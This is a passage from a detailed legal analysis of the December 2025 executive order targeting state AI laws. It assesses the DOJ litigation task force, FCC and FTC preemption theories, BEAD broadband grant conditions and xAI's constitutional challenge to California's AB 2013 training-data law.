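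Section 8 required David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The White House published its framework in March 2026.

Section 9 requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so the order gives them no new powers. Under the same section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government, so California could not sue merely because an agency had ignored one of the order's exemptions.

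Under the order, the task force may challenge laws on the Commerce list "if appropriate", as well as other laws, and does not have to wait for Commerce. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* instead describes a sequence in which Commerce first identifies laws and then refers them to the task force.

### What changed after the leaked draft

The signed order names only Colorado's act, but the draft that leaked in November 2025 also criticised SB 53. The draft blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) judged that dropping the reference to SB 53 lowered the chance of federal action against that law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

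That is only a modest improvement for California, because the instructions to agencies hardly changed. Commerce must still look for laws that compel disclosure, and the FCC must still consider a standard that would displace state reporting rules. Bullock expected the FCC's targets to include SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The White House also added an exemption for child safety laws, which the draft had not mentioned. Bullock found the omission surprising because earlier Republican preemption proposals had usually made some concession on child safety.

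### Which California laws the exemptions cover

Under Section 8, the legislative proposal must not preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure, or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The infrastructure exemption does not cover general permitting reforms. A final item, "other topics as shall be determined", lets the White House add to the list.

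The table applies these categories to California's main AI laws and to the purchasing standards that Governor Newsom ordered in March 2026.

| California measure | Closest exemption | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Child safety | Probably nearly all of it |
| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Child safety | The duties towards minors; less clearly the suicide protocol and the rule on disclosing that a chatbot is an AI, which also protect adults |
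| Newsom's purchasing standards | State procurement | Yes |
| SB 53 (frontier models) | None | No |
| AB 2013 (training data) | None | No |
| SB 942, as amended by SB 1000 (labels on AI-generated media) | None | No |
| AB 489 (posing as health professionals) | None | No |
| AB 316 (the "autonomous AI" defence) | None | No |
| SB 947 (automated discipline and dismissal) | None for private employers | No |

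The exemptions therefore don't cover SB 53 and AB 2013, the two laws that most directly regulate AI developers. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, as The Markup noted, so it has more to lose.

A state might try to bring a law under the exemption by adding child safety provisions. Bullock pointed out that the category is broad and poorly defined, and that legislators could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes this way. But this might not work, since the White House opposed all of Utah's HB 286, which combined child-protection plans with safety plans for frontier models.

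The exemptions also apply only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force, the Commerce list, the funding conditions or the work of the FCC and FTC. The Justice Department could therefore sue over SB 243 or SB 1119 without breaching the order. Some conservative commentators thought that federal agencies would leave child safety laws alone anyway. Bullock agreed that the exemption gave some indication of the administration's preferences, but doubted that agencies could follow a blanket policy when so many laws might qualify.

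### Orders and results

| Task | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department creates the task force | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce publishes its evaluation of state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in June, with no sign of it since |
| FTC issues a policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed version on 1 July; apparently no final version |
| FCC opens a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in June |
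| White House advisers recommend legislation | None | Framework published on 20 March |

Accounts of the Commerce list conflict. AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026) reports that both the list and the FTC's statement appeared on 11 March, the day they were due. It is wrong about the FTC's statement, because the FTC's announcement shows that it was still asking for comments on a proposed statement in July.

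The claim about Commerce is very probably wrong too. On 24 April, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) described the evaluation as having been due by 11 March. In a June paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, the lawyer Andy Jung wrote that Commerce had yet to publish it. Jung's paper is slightly out of date in places, as it describes Colorado's governor as expected to sign a bill that he had already signed in May. But its account of the FTC's delay was correct, and no such list appears to be on the Commerce Department's website. The wiki most likely recorded the deadline as if Commerce had met it.

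California's laws therefore seem not to have been officially designated as onerous, whatever individual officials think of them. The delay has also helped the state at the FCC, whose deadline does not start to run until the list comes out. The order does not prevent the FCC's chairman from opening a proceeding earlier, but in June Jung described the commission as "in limbo".

The FTC said in April that its statement would come "very soon". It published the proposal 202 days after Trump signed the order, 112 days past the deadline. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) treats the proposal as compliance with the order. That reading is generous, because the order called for a policy statement and the FTC had produced only a draft.

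### The task force's structure and record

Attorney General Pam Bondi's memo made the attorney general, or someone she chose, chair of the task force. The associate attorney general, the department's third-ranking official, is vice chair. The other members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the deputy attorney general, the associate attorney general and the solicitor general, who represents the government in the Supreme Court. Bondi could add others. The memo repeats the order's instruction to consult White House advisers about which state laws to challenge, so political staff have a formal role in choosing targets.

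The task force's best-known case is in Colorado. On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the state's AI Act, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court order three days later made the pause binding. Jung counted this as the task force's first win. The state then replaced the act, so no judge decided whether it was lawful, and the case set no precedent that the department could use against California.

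The department intervened again in August, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to make fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the law had passed both chambers almost unanimously. xAI sued three days before it took effect on 1 August. The department then filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view without becoming a party to the case. The filing cited the December 2025 order, though it is unclear whether the task force wrote it.

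The department's lawyers argued that Minnesota defines intimate parts of the body more broadly than federal law does. They said, for example, that the state ban would apply to an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, while the federal law would not. They also warned that excessive state measures could harm national and economic security. A state law can be broader than a federal one and still stand, unless Congress meant the federal rule to be an upper limit or the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose.

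The Minnesota case is the best evidence so far of how little the child safety exemption restrains the department. Protecting children is an obvious purpose of a ban on nudification, though the ban also protects adults and so might not fall wholly within the exemption. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, cited the record of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of them of children.

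In both cases xAI sued first and the department supported it. Jung expected the department to have more difficulty with cases it brought alone. A company can point to how a law harms it, whereas the federal government would usually have to show harm to a federal interest. Lawsuits are also slow, and each can challenge only one state's laws. The threat of a suit can still influence legislators, as can direct pressure like the White House applied in Utah.

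In November 2026 the Justice Department set up another AI group, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Trump had signed an order in September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new group has a different job, which is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Its stated aim is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Neither description mentions challenges to state laws, and it is unclear how the new group affects the one Bondi created in January.

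### What an agency needs in order to preempt

For an agency to displace a state law, several things must be true:

- Congress has given the agency authority over the subject.
- That authority includes the power to make binding rules that override state law, whether Congress said so expressly or implied it.
- The agency has made such a rule by the proper procedure.
- The state law conflicts with the rule, or the rule lawfully excludes state regulation of the subject.

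Recent Supreme Court decisions have made the first two conditions harder to meet. In 2024 the Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Using an old statute to override many states' AI laws would very likely count as such a matter.

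The Commerce Department's evaluation does not meet the third condition, since a list of laws is not a rule. Under President Joe Biden, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to make frontier developers report to it. That attempt was controversial, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, which mentions gathering information from industry. The December 2025 order instead gave the question of a disclosure standard to the FCC, and Bullock knew of no comparable power at that agency.

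The Justice Department does not need rule-making power, because it asks courts to apply existing law, but there is little federal law on AI to apply. Bullock predicted "slim pickings" for preemption suits until federal agencies issued new regulations. He also reasoned that if an existing regulation clearly overrode a costly state law, the affected companies would probably have sued already. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* similarly describes the administration's strategy as resting almost entirely on implied preemption and constitutional theories that are "fragile or untested in application". The constitutional theories do not depend on any agency's power to preempt, and they are the more serious threat to SB 53.

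### The FCC and a national disclosure standard

Of the tasks in the order, the FCC's may matter most for SB 53. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A valid federal disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state rules could remove much of what those laws require.

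The FCC regulates communications, including telephone services and broadcasting. After the White House's AI Action Plan raised the idea of FCC preemption in July 2025, the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, said it was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act gave it power over AI. But the act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Sending a chatbot's answers over a network does not change that, just as sending bank transfers and medical records over a network does not let the FCC write the rules for banks and hospitals.

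Even some supporters of preemption reject this route. Bullock cites a paper by Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly favours overriding state AI laws but found it "highly unlikely" that the FCC could do so under the current statute. Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge largely agreed. Because the two disagree about the policy, their agreement about the law is fairly good evidence of how a court would rule.

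The FCC has also lost a preemption case on broadband, a subject much closer to its usual work. During the Obama administration, it tried to override North Carolina and Tennessee laws that restricted city-run networks. An appeals court overturned the attempt in 2016, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*. If the commission could not override state limits on broadband, it would have a harder time overriding state rules on how companies assess the risk of biological weapons.

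A federal standard for incident reports would not need to preempt state law, because SB 53 already lets California accept one. The FCC could try to design a standard that the state would approve, but the order calls for one that overrides state laws.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's proposal comes closer than any other agency action to claiming that existing federal law displaces a state AI law. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The proposed statement's title refers to the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.

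The FTC argues that people generally use AI systems to get accurate predictions, recommendations or information, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, misleads its users and may violate Section 5. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would apply this to systems that pursue undisclosed objectives in place of those that users request or reasonably expect. The FTC reasons that a state law requiring such steering would require something that federal law forbids. In its announcement, the agency uses Colorado's AI Act as its example and calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

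Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* calls the proposal's approach to deception a significant new theory. Deception cases usually concern false claims about a product, but the proposal would extend deception to how a company designs and optimises a model.

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants and tells employers that the scores predict performance. Without telling the employers, it has adjusted the scores so that men and women pass at similar rates. On the FTC's theory, the company has deceived the employers. If a state law required both the adjustment and silence about it, the company could not obey both state and federal law. But if the state law allows disclosure, the company can comply with both by telling employers about the adjustment. Bullock made this point before the proposal came out, noting that an untruthful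 output need not be deceptive if the company gives consumers enough information.

The theory also depends on a doubtful reading of the Colorado act. The act required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. It did not require them to produce false outputs. Bullock, who thought the act was a bad law, argued that it could have required an untruthful output only where another valid law already required one.

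The privacy group EPIC attacked the proposal more directly in comments filed on 31 July. EPIC (2026) argued that a company does not deceive anyone by complying with a law that protects consumers from harm by AI, that the FTC had failed to show how compliance could be deceptive, and that the FTC had no authority to preempt state laws in any case. The argument about deception is strongest where the state law is public and the company is open about what it does. It is weaker if a company advertises perfect neutrality while adjusting its outputs to satisfy a state, because the advertisement could then be false. Even then, the FTC could act against the advertisement without overriding the state law.

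The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signatories also wrote that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by having the commission decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that adding disclaimers would make this worse. They feared "jawboning", or informal government pressure on companies over their systems' outputs. The administration makes a similar complaint about state laws that it thinks dictate AI models' outputs.

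The FTC meets the first condition for preemption better than the FCC does. Section 5 covers most businesses, and it clearly covers an AI company that lies to its customers. The agency can also make binding rules about deceptive practices, though the procedure is slow. But a policy statement is guidance on how the agency reads the law, and two Supreme Court justices have doubted that such agency policy can preempt state law at all. As far as Bullock could find, the FTC had never used the ban on deception to displace a state civil rights or consumer protection law. During Biden's term, the FTC took nearly the opposite position, issuing guidance that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could itself be unfair or deceptive.

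The proposal's main example was the Colorado act, which the state had already repealed in May, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The theory fits California's laws less well. SB 53 and AB 2013 require companies to publish information about their models but do not dictate what the models output. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what Section 5 already does. SB 243 does restrict some chatbot outputs, since operators must try to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. But operators must also publish the details of their protocol for doing this, so it would be hard to call the restriction hidden.

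The comment period ended on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement by December. A final statement would not stop California from enforcing any of its laws, but it could make companies nervous about complying. If the FTC sued a company over outputs that a state law required, the company could reply that it had no choice, and a judge would have to decide whether the two laws conflicted.

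## Whether federal broadband money can change state law

The December 2025 order also uses federal grants to pressure states. Unlike preemption, a grant condition is part of an offer, so a state can keep its laws intact by giving up the money. If it takes the money, it accepts the condition, which may include a promise not to enforce some of its own laws.

The order relies mainly on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet. By December 2026 the administration had used BEAD to demand that states stop enforcing certain broadband rules, but apparently had not yet made any such demand about AI laws.

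### How BEAD works

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, allocates the money to states, and internet providers compete for subgrants from each state to build networks. NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025) require states to give priority to "unserved" homes and businesses, which have no connection or one slower than 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. A provider that wins a subgrant has four years to start offering service, and the state reimburses its costs.

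If a state's construction plan costs less than its allocation, the remainder becomes non-deployment funds. Proposed uses include digital skills training, help buying devices and better emergency call systems.

The remainder is unusually large because NTIA overhauled the programme in June 2025, favouring the cheapest technology over fibre-optic cable. About half the budget will now go to construction, which leaves about $21 billion. In the same overhaul, NTIA withdrew its approval for non-deployment spending, according to *Roth* (2026) in Broadband Breakfast, so states did not have permission to spend their full allocations.

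### What the order demands

Section 5 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to issue a policy notice on the leftover money, known as non-deployment funds. According to the text in the Federal Register, states with AI laws that Commerce has identified as onerous must be ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The condition does not apply to the money for building networks. It also depends on a list of onerous laws that Commerce apparently has not published, so there is no official basis yet for excluding California.

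The same section requires all federal agencies to review their discretionary grants and determine whether they may bar states that receive them from passing AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. These laws include any that the AI Litigation Task Force challenges, so a state could face this demand before a judge had ruled on its law.

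### The money in 2026

NTIA missed the deadline for the notice. On 6 March 2026, five days before it was due, the agency's head, Arielle Roth, said she needed more time to review comments and hear from state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The delay affected the guidance on how states could spend the money and the decision on which states were ineligible.

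About $20 billion was still on hold on 30 June, when Roth testified to a House subcommittee. She promised guidance "this summer". Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that, when asked about AI laws, she said there was "no final decision" on the policy notice and that the outcome would comply with the law.

The notice NTIA published on 3 September instead opened another round of construction funding, for unserved homes and businesses that the earlier round had missed. An agency spokesperson said the next day that this was the guidance Roth had promised, and that other uses of the money would have to wait until NTIA had a better idea of the new round's cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gives a timetable of up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's review.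 If each stage took its full time, the round would end in early June 2027.

The new round will also shrink the sum that the administration can withhold over AI laws. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. States were still waiting for guidance on the remaining money at the end of September, when senators pressed NTIA about it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). They may never receive all of it, since an NTIA official had earlier declined to rule out cancelling the funds (Broadband Breakfast, *A Staredown Between States and NTIA Over the Future of ‘Non-Deployment’ Funding*).

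No published BEAD condition appears to mention AI laws. The programme's general terms don't mention them, and were last updated by NTIA in November 2025, before Trump signed the order. Neither Broadband Breakfast nor Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported an AI condition in the September notice. NTIA can attach specific conditions to an individual state's award, but California's public dispute with the agency has been about broadband rules.

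### California's grant and Condition 50

California's BEAD allocation is up to $1.86 billion, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which runs the programme for the state. In December 2025 the state proposed spending $1.58 billion of this on construction. Fierce Network (2026) reported that NTIA approved a smaller plan in July 2026, with $1.42 billion for 270,571 homes and businesses. That leaves at most about $440 million in non-deployment funds, and the new construction round may use some of it.

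The $1.42 billion came with a clause called Condition 50. A state that accepts it agrees not to enforce net neutrality rules, or rules on broadband prices and terms of service, against any provider that receives BEAD money. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites and apps, or charging them for faster delivery. The agreement covers all of a provider's customers in the state, including those whose connections BEAD did not pay for.

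The commitment would last about 14 years. It applies during construction, which can take four years, and then until ten years after the end of the year in which the state closes out the subgrant. If the state closed out the subgrant in 2030, California could not enforce the rules against the provider until the end of 2040.

Five national companies (Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX) are due to receive about 69% of California's construction money, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026). Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who opposes the condition, argued that it would also stop California from enforcing a law against slowing firefighters' mobile connections during emergencies. Another rule at risk requires Verizon to offer low-income households a $20-a-month plan. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that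 also opposes the condition, put the cost to Californians at up to $16 billion through 2040, more than 11 times the grant.

Governor Newsom had until 1 November to accept the federal broadband money (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). Van Schewick urged him to challenge Condition 50 in court first. California instead became the last state to take the money (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*), while disputing the terms.

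In a letter dated 2 November, the CPUC told the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. It argued that it could not waive its duties under state law or bind other California agencies that enforce the rules. NTIA replied that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement" (Dispute Index, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*, 2026). Neenan concluded that the federal government was not giving California's concerns much weight (*NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). Van Schewick thought the letter preserved the state's legal arguments but left the terms unchanged.

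The letter mostly postpones the conflict. Condition 50 requires California to repeat its commitment in every contract with a provider, which would let the provider enforce it. The CPUC said it would sign these contracts only if the two sides resolved their disagreements. If the contracts omit the commitment, NTIA will treat the state as breaking the terms, which puts the whole award at risk, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA tells BEAD subgrantees to flag states that alter required contract language*.

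Condition 50 does not affect SB 53, AB 2013 or SB 243, even if a company that receives BEAD money also develops AI, because those laws regulate AI and not broadband service.

| | Condition 50 | AI condition in the December 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Rules on broadband prices, terms of service and net neutrality | AI laws that Commerce identifies as onerous |
| California money at stake | $1.42 billion for construction | Up to about $440 million in leftover funds |
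| What it does | Bars the state from enforcing the rules against funded providers | Makes the state ineligible for the leftover funds |
| Position in December 2026 | In the award terms; California disputes it | Apparently not issued |

Under Condition 50, a state receives money in return for a promise, so California could accept the money while disputing what it had promised. It could not do this with the AI condition, because the order would exclude any state that has an onerous AI law. California would have to change the law, go without the money or sue.

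### Whether Congress authorised the conditions

The Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending, so an agency needs authority from Congress to attach a condition to a grant. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this rule to an order from Trump's first term. The order would have withheld grants from cities and counties that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and the court held that the executive branch could not do this without authorisation from Congress.

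This precedent is probably California's best argument against an AI condition. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told Roth in June that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". The Senate had also considered linking broadband money to state AI laws in 2025 and rejected the idea. Government Technology adds that the law requires non-deployment funds to be distributed, which would make it harder to justify withholding them for an unrelated reason.

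NTIA has the power to issue guidance to ensure that states carry out BEAD projects in a "timely and effective manner". It used this power to justify Condition 50, arguing that price and net neutrality rules raise providers' costs and deter investment. To use the same power against SB 53, the agency would have to explain how an AI developer's safety reports delay broadband construction.

Parts of NTIA's reasoning are open to doubt even for Condition 50. The infrastructure law forbids NTIA from regulating broadband prices, and the agency infers that Congress would not want states to do so either. But a limit on a federal agency does not normally limit the states. NTIA also argues that rules at locations outside BEAD could weaken a provider's finances and cause it to abandon its BEAD projects. This is more plausible for a small rural provider than for Comcast or AT&T.

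### Clear notice, relevance and coercion

The Supreme Court has also limited grant conditions to protect the states. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), it compared federal grants to contracts and held that Congress must state any conditions unambiguously, so that states know what they are agreeing to. The 2021 law gave states no sign that their AI laws might affect their funding. The administration could argue that a policy notice would give states enough warning before they took the leftover money, but Congress itself must make the conditions clear. In 2023 the appeals court in Atlanta found a condition on pandemic aid too vague and held that a Treasury regulation could not fix the problem. That ruling does not bind courts in California, but it would help the state's case.

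The word "onerous" also raises a notice problem, because until Commerce publishes its list, California cannot know whether it would have to give up SB 53, AB 2013, both or neither.

A condition must also relate to the purpose of the federal programme. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21 because the condition served road safety. Courts have not applied this test very strictly. Roth suggested a possible connection when she described a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI. The order requires the policy notice to explain how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD but, as the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out, does not explain this itself. Faster networks help people use AI, but SB 53 does not regulate the companies that build them. Condition 50 is much more closely related to the programme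 because the rules it targets apply to broadband providers.

California would find it harder to show coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding, which made up more than 10% of the average state's budget, for refusing to expand the programme. The highway money in *Dole* was less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget. California spends more than $300 billion a year, so a one-off loss of $440 million would be about 0.15% of one year's budget. Even the full $1.42 billion would be less than 0.5%. The claim would be stronger if many agencies used the order's provision on discretionary grants at the same time and threatened a large share of the state's federal income.

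California would need to win on only one of these grounds. Some state attorneys general are ready to sue if NTIA denies their states non-deployment funds, according to Community Networks' *NTIA Signals It Will Follow Law on Non-Deployment Funds*. But until NTIA issues the AI condition, a court would probably consider a challenge to it premature. The threat to withhold funds has not deterred California so far. Newsom signed several more AI laws in September 2026, while the state's leftover funds were still on hold.

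## Whether California's laws survive constitutional challenge

By December 2026 the federal government had apparently not sued over any California AI law. The main constitutional challenge came from xAI, which sued over AB 2013 three days before the law took effect. The company lost its first attempt to block the law and argued its appeal on 18 November. Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court.

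California's laws are fairly safe from the argument that they burden interstate commerce. They are more vulnerable to the argument that they force companies to speak, which the Ninth Circuit accepted on 9 November 2026 when it ruled against parts of California's climate disclosure rules. AB 2013 has a good chance of surviving under that decision's reasoning, but some of SB 53 may not survive.

### xAI's suit against the training data law

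xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025 in a federal district court in California. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its claims rest on the First, Fifth and 14th Amendments, as Simpson sets out:

- **Taking of property.** Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. xAI argues that details of its training data are trade secrets, which lose their value once competitors can read them.
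- **Compelled speech.** xAI argues that California is breaching the First Amendment by forcing it to talk about how it builds Grok.
- **Vagueness.** The 14th Amendment requires a law to give fair warning of what it demands. xAI complains that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and gives an open-ended list of topics.

The day after it sued, xAI posted a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require disclosing more. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction. To get one, a company must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that without the injunction it would suffer harm a later judgment could not repair. xAI pointed to compliance costs that it had "no hope of recovering from the state", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

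California replied that xAI lacked standing, the concrete injury a party needs to sue, but Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had published only part of what the law might require and plainly did not want to publish more, while the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company. In the Ninth Circuit, that is enough to make the threat of enforcement credible. The state could have clarified its plans in a filing after the February hearing, but xAI told the judge that the state had still not properly done so, according to Weld's *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

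A developer that only partly complies with a disclosure law may therefore be able to challenge it before the state sues.

### Why the judge refused to block AB 2013

Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets were. A company has to describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows. xAI had written that many AI companies' datasets overlap and that the differences matter commercially, but it had not alleged that its own data was unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned the data in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

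xAI could repair this weakness with evidence, which courts often let companies file under seal. It would then have to show that it had good reason to expect secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property, but that disclosing them could be a taking only where the company had handed over its data under a legal promise of confidentiality.

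Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, but the law covers models released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that this retroactive reach could help xAI's claim. The claim is weaker for newer versions of Grok, because xAI knew about the law when it built them. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If the state accepts those as sufficient, xAI will find it hard to argue that compliance means giving away secrets.

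The First Amendment claim came closest to succeeding. Its outcome depends heavily on which of these tests a court applies:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
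| *Zauderer* (1985) | Purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures by businesses | The disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

Bernal started from *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a Ninth Circuit decision (2025) on an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report information about their prices. The court held that these reports are commercial speech because they contain economic information about products on sale. Under *Stolfi*, a law that requires a company to speak directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

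Although a training data summary is not an advertisement, the usual example of commercial speech, Bernal found that it similarly gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought it strained credulity for xAI to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. But he found too little evidence to decide whether California could have achieved its aim with a less demanding law.

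xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", he wrote, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success, so a possibility was not enough. Bernal's order is good news for California, but it leaves the state with work to do at trial.

xAI also argued that California wanted to expose datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", which would make the law an attempt to influence what models say. Bernal noted that the phrase came from a labour federation that had lobbied for the bill. Neither the statute nor any legislator had used it.

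On vagueness, the judge observed that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. A list of topics can also give fair warning even if it is incomplete. He left open whether AB 2013 covers systems that a company licenses from another developer, because xAI had not alleged that it used any such systems.

The California Department of Justice celebrated a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

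### The appeal

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his court until the Ninth Circuit rules. In its opening brief of May 2026, the company called his decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It wants strict scrutiny. It also argues for limiting *Zauderer* to laws that prevent deceptive advertising, or at most to speech that proposes a sale. AB 2013 applies whether or not a company has misled anyone, so it would fall outside the first of these limits and probably the second.

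xAI's best practical argument came in its reply brief of 4 September. Even a partial list of sources, it wrote, could tell rivals what data to collect for their own models, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. This is plausible for an unusual source, such as a licensed archive that nobody else had thought of using. It is much less plausible for a phrase like "publicly available internet data".

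Bonta answered in July that AB 2013 requires disclosure of facts that help consumers choose a product, which he called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). California also argues that the summaries help people trace the source of a model's biases or limitations. xAI can use that argument, because it has said all along that the law is about bias.

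Several groups filed briefs for California that month. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST, wrote for itself and 28 scholars and organisations. It compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply *Zauderer*. It addressed the question of burden by citing the documents about new models that xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, also asked for a relaxed test. It argued that transparency laws serve the First Amendment's purposes by giving people accurate information about products.

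In another brief, AI researchers and two policy groups wrote that undisclosed training data can hide personal information, illegal material or benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data included a test's questions, which inflates its score. This directly counters xAI's claim that the information is useless, although a high-level summary might not reveal any of these problems.

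At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The state needs a convincing answer, because almost any fact about a company could help some customer decide whether to buy from it. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.

If xAI wins, the immediate effect may be small. The company asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against xAI, and since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) federal judges have had little power to protect companies that did not sue. The court's reasoning would matter more. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling could threaten SB 53 and the frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois. But the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in the western states, so judges elsewhere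 could decline to follow them.

### What the climate ruling means for AB 2013

Nine days before the xAI hearing, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which business groups challenged two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with revenue above $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change.

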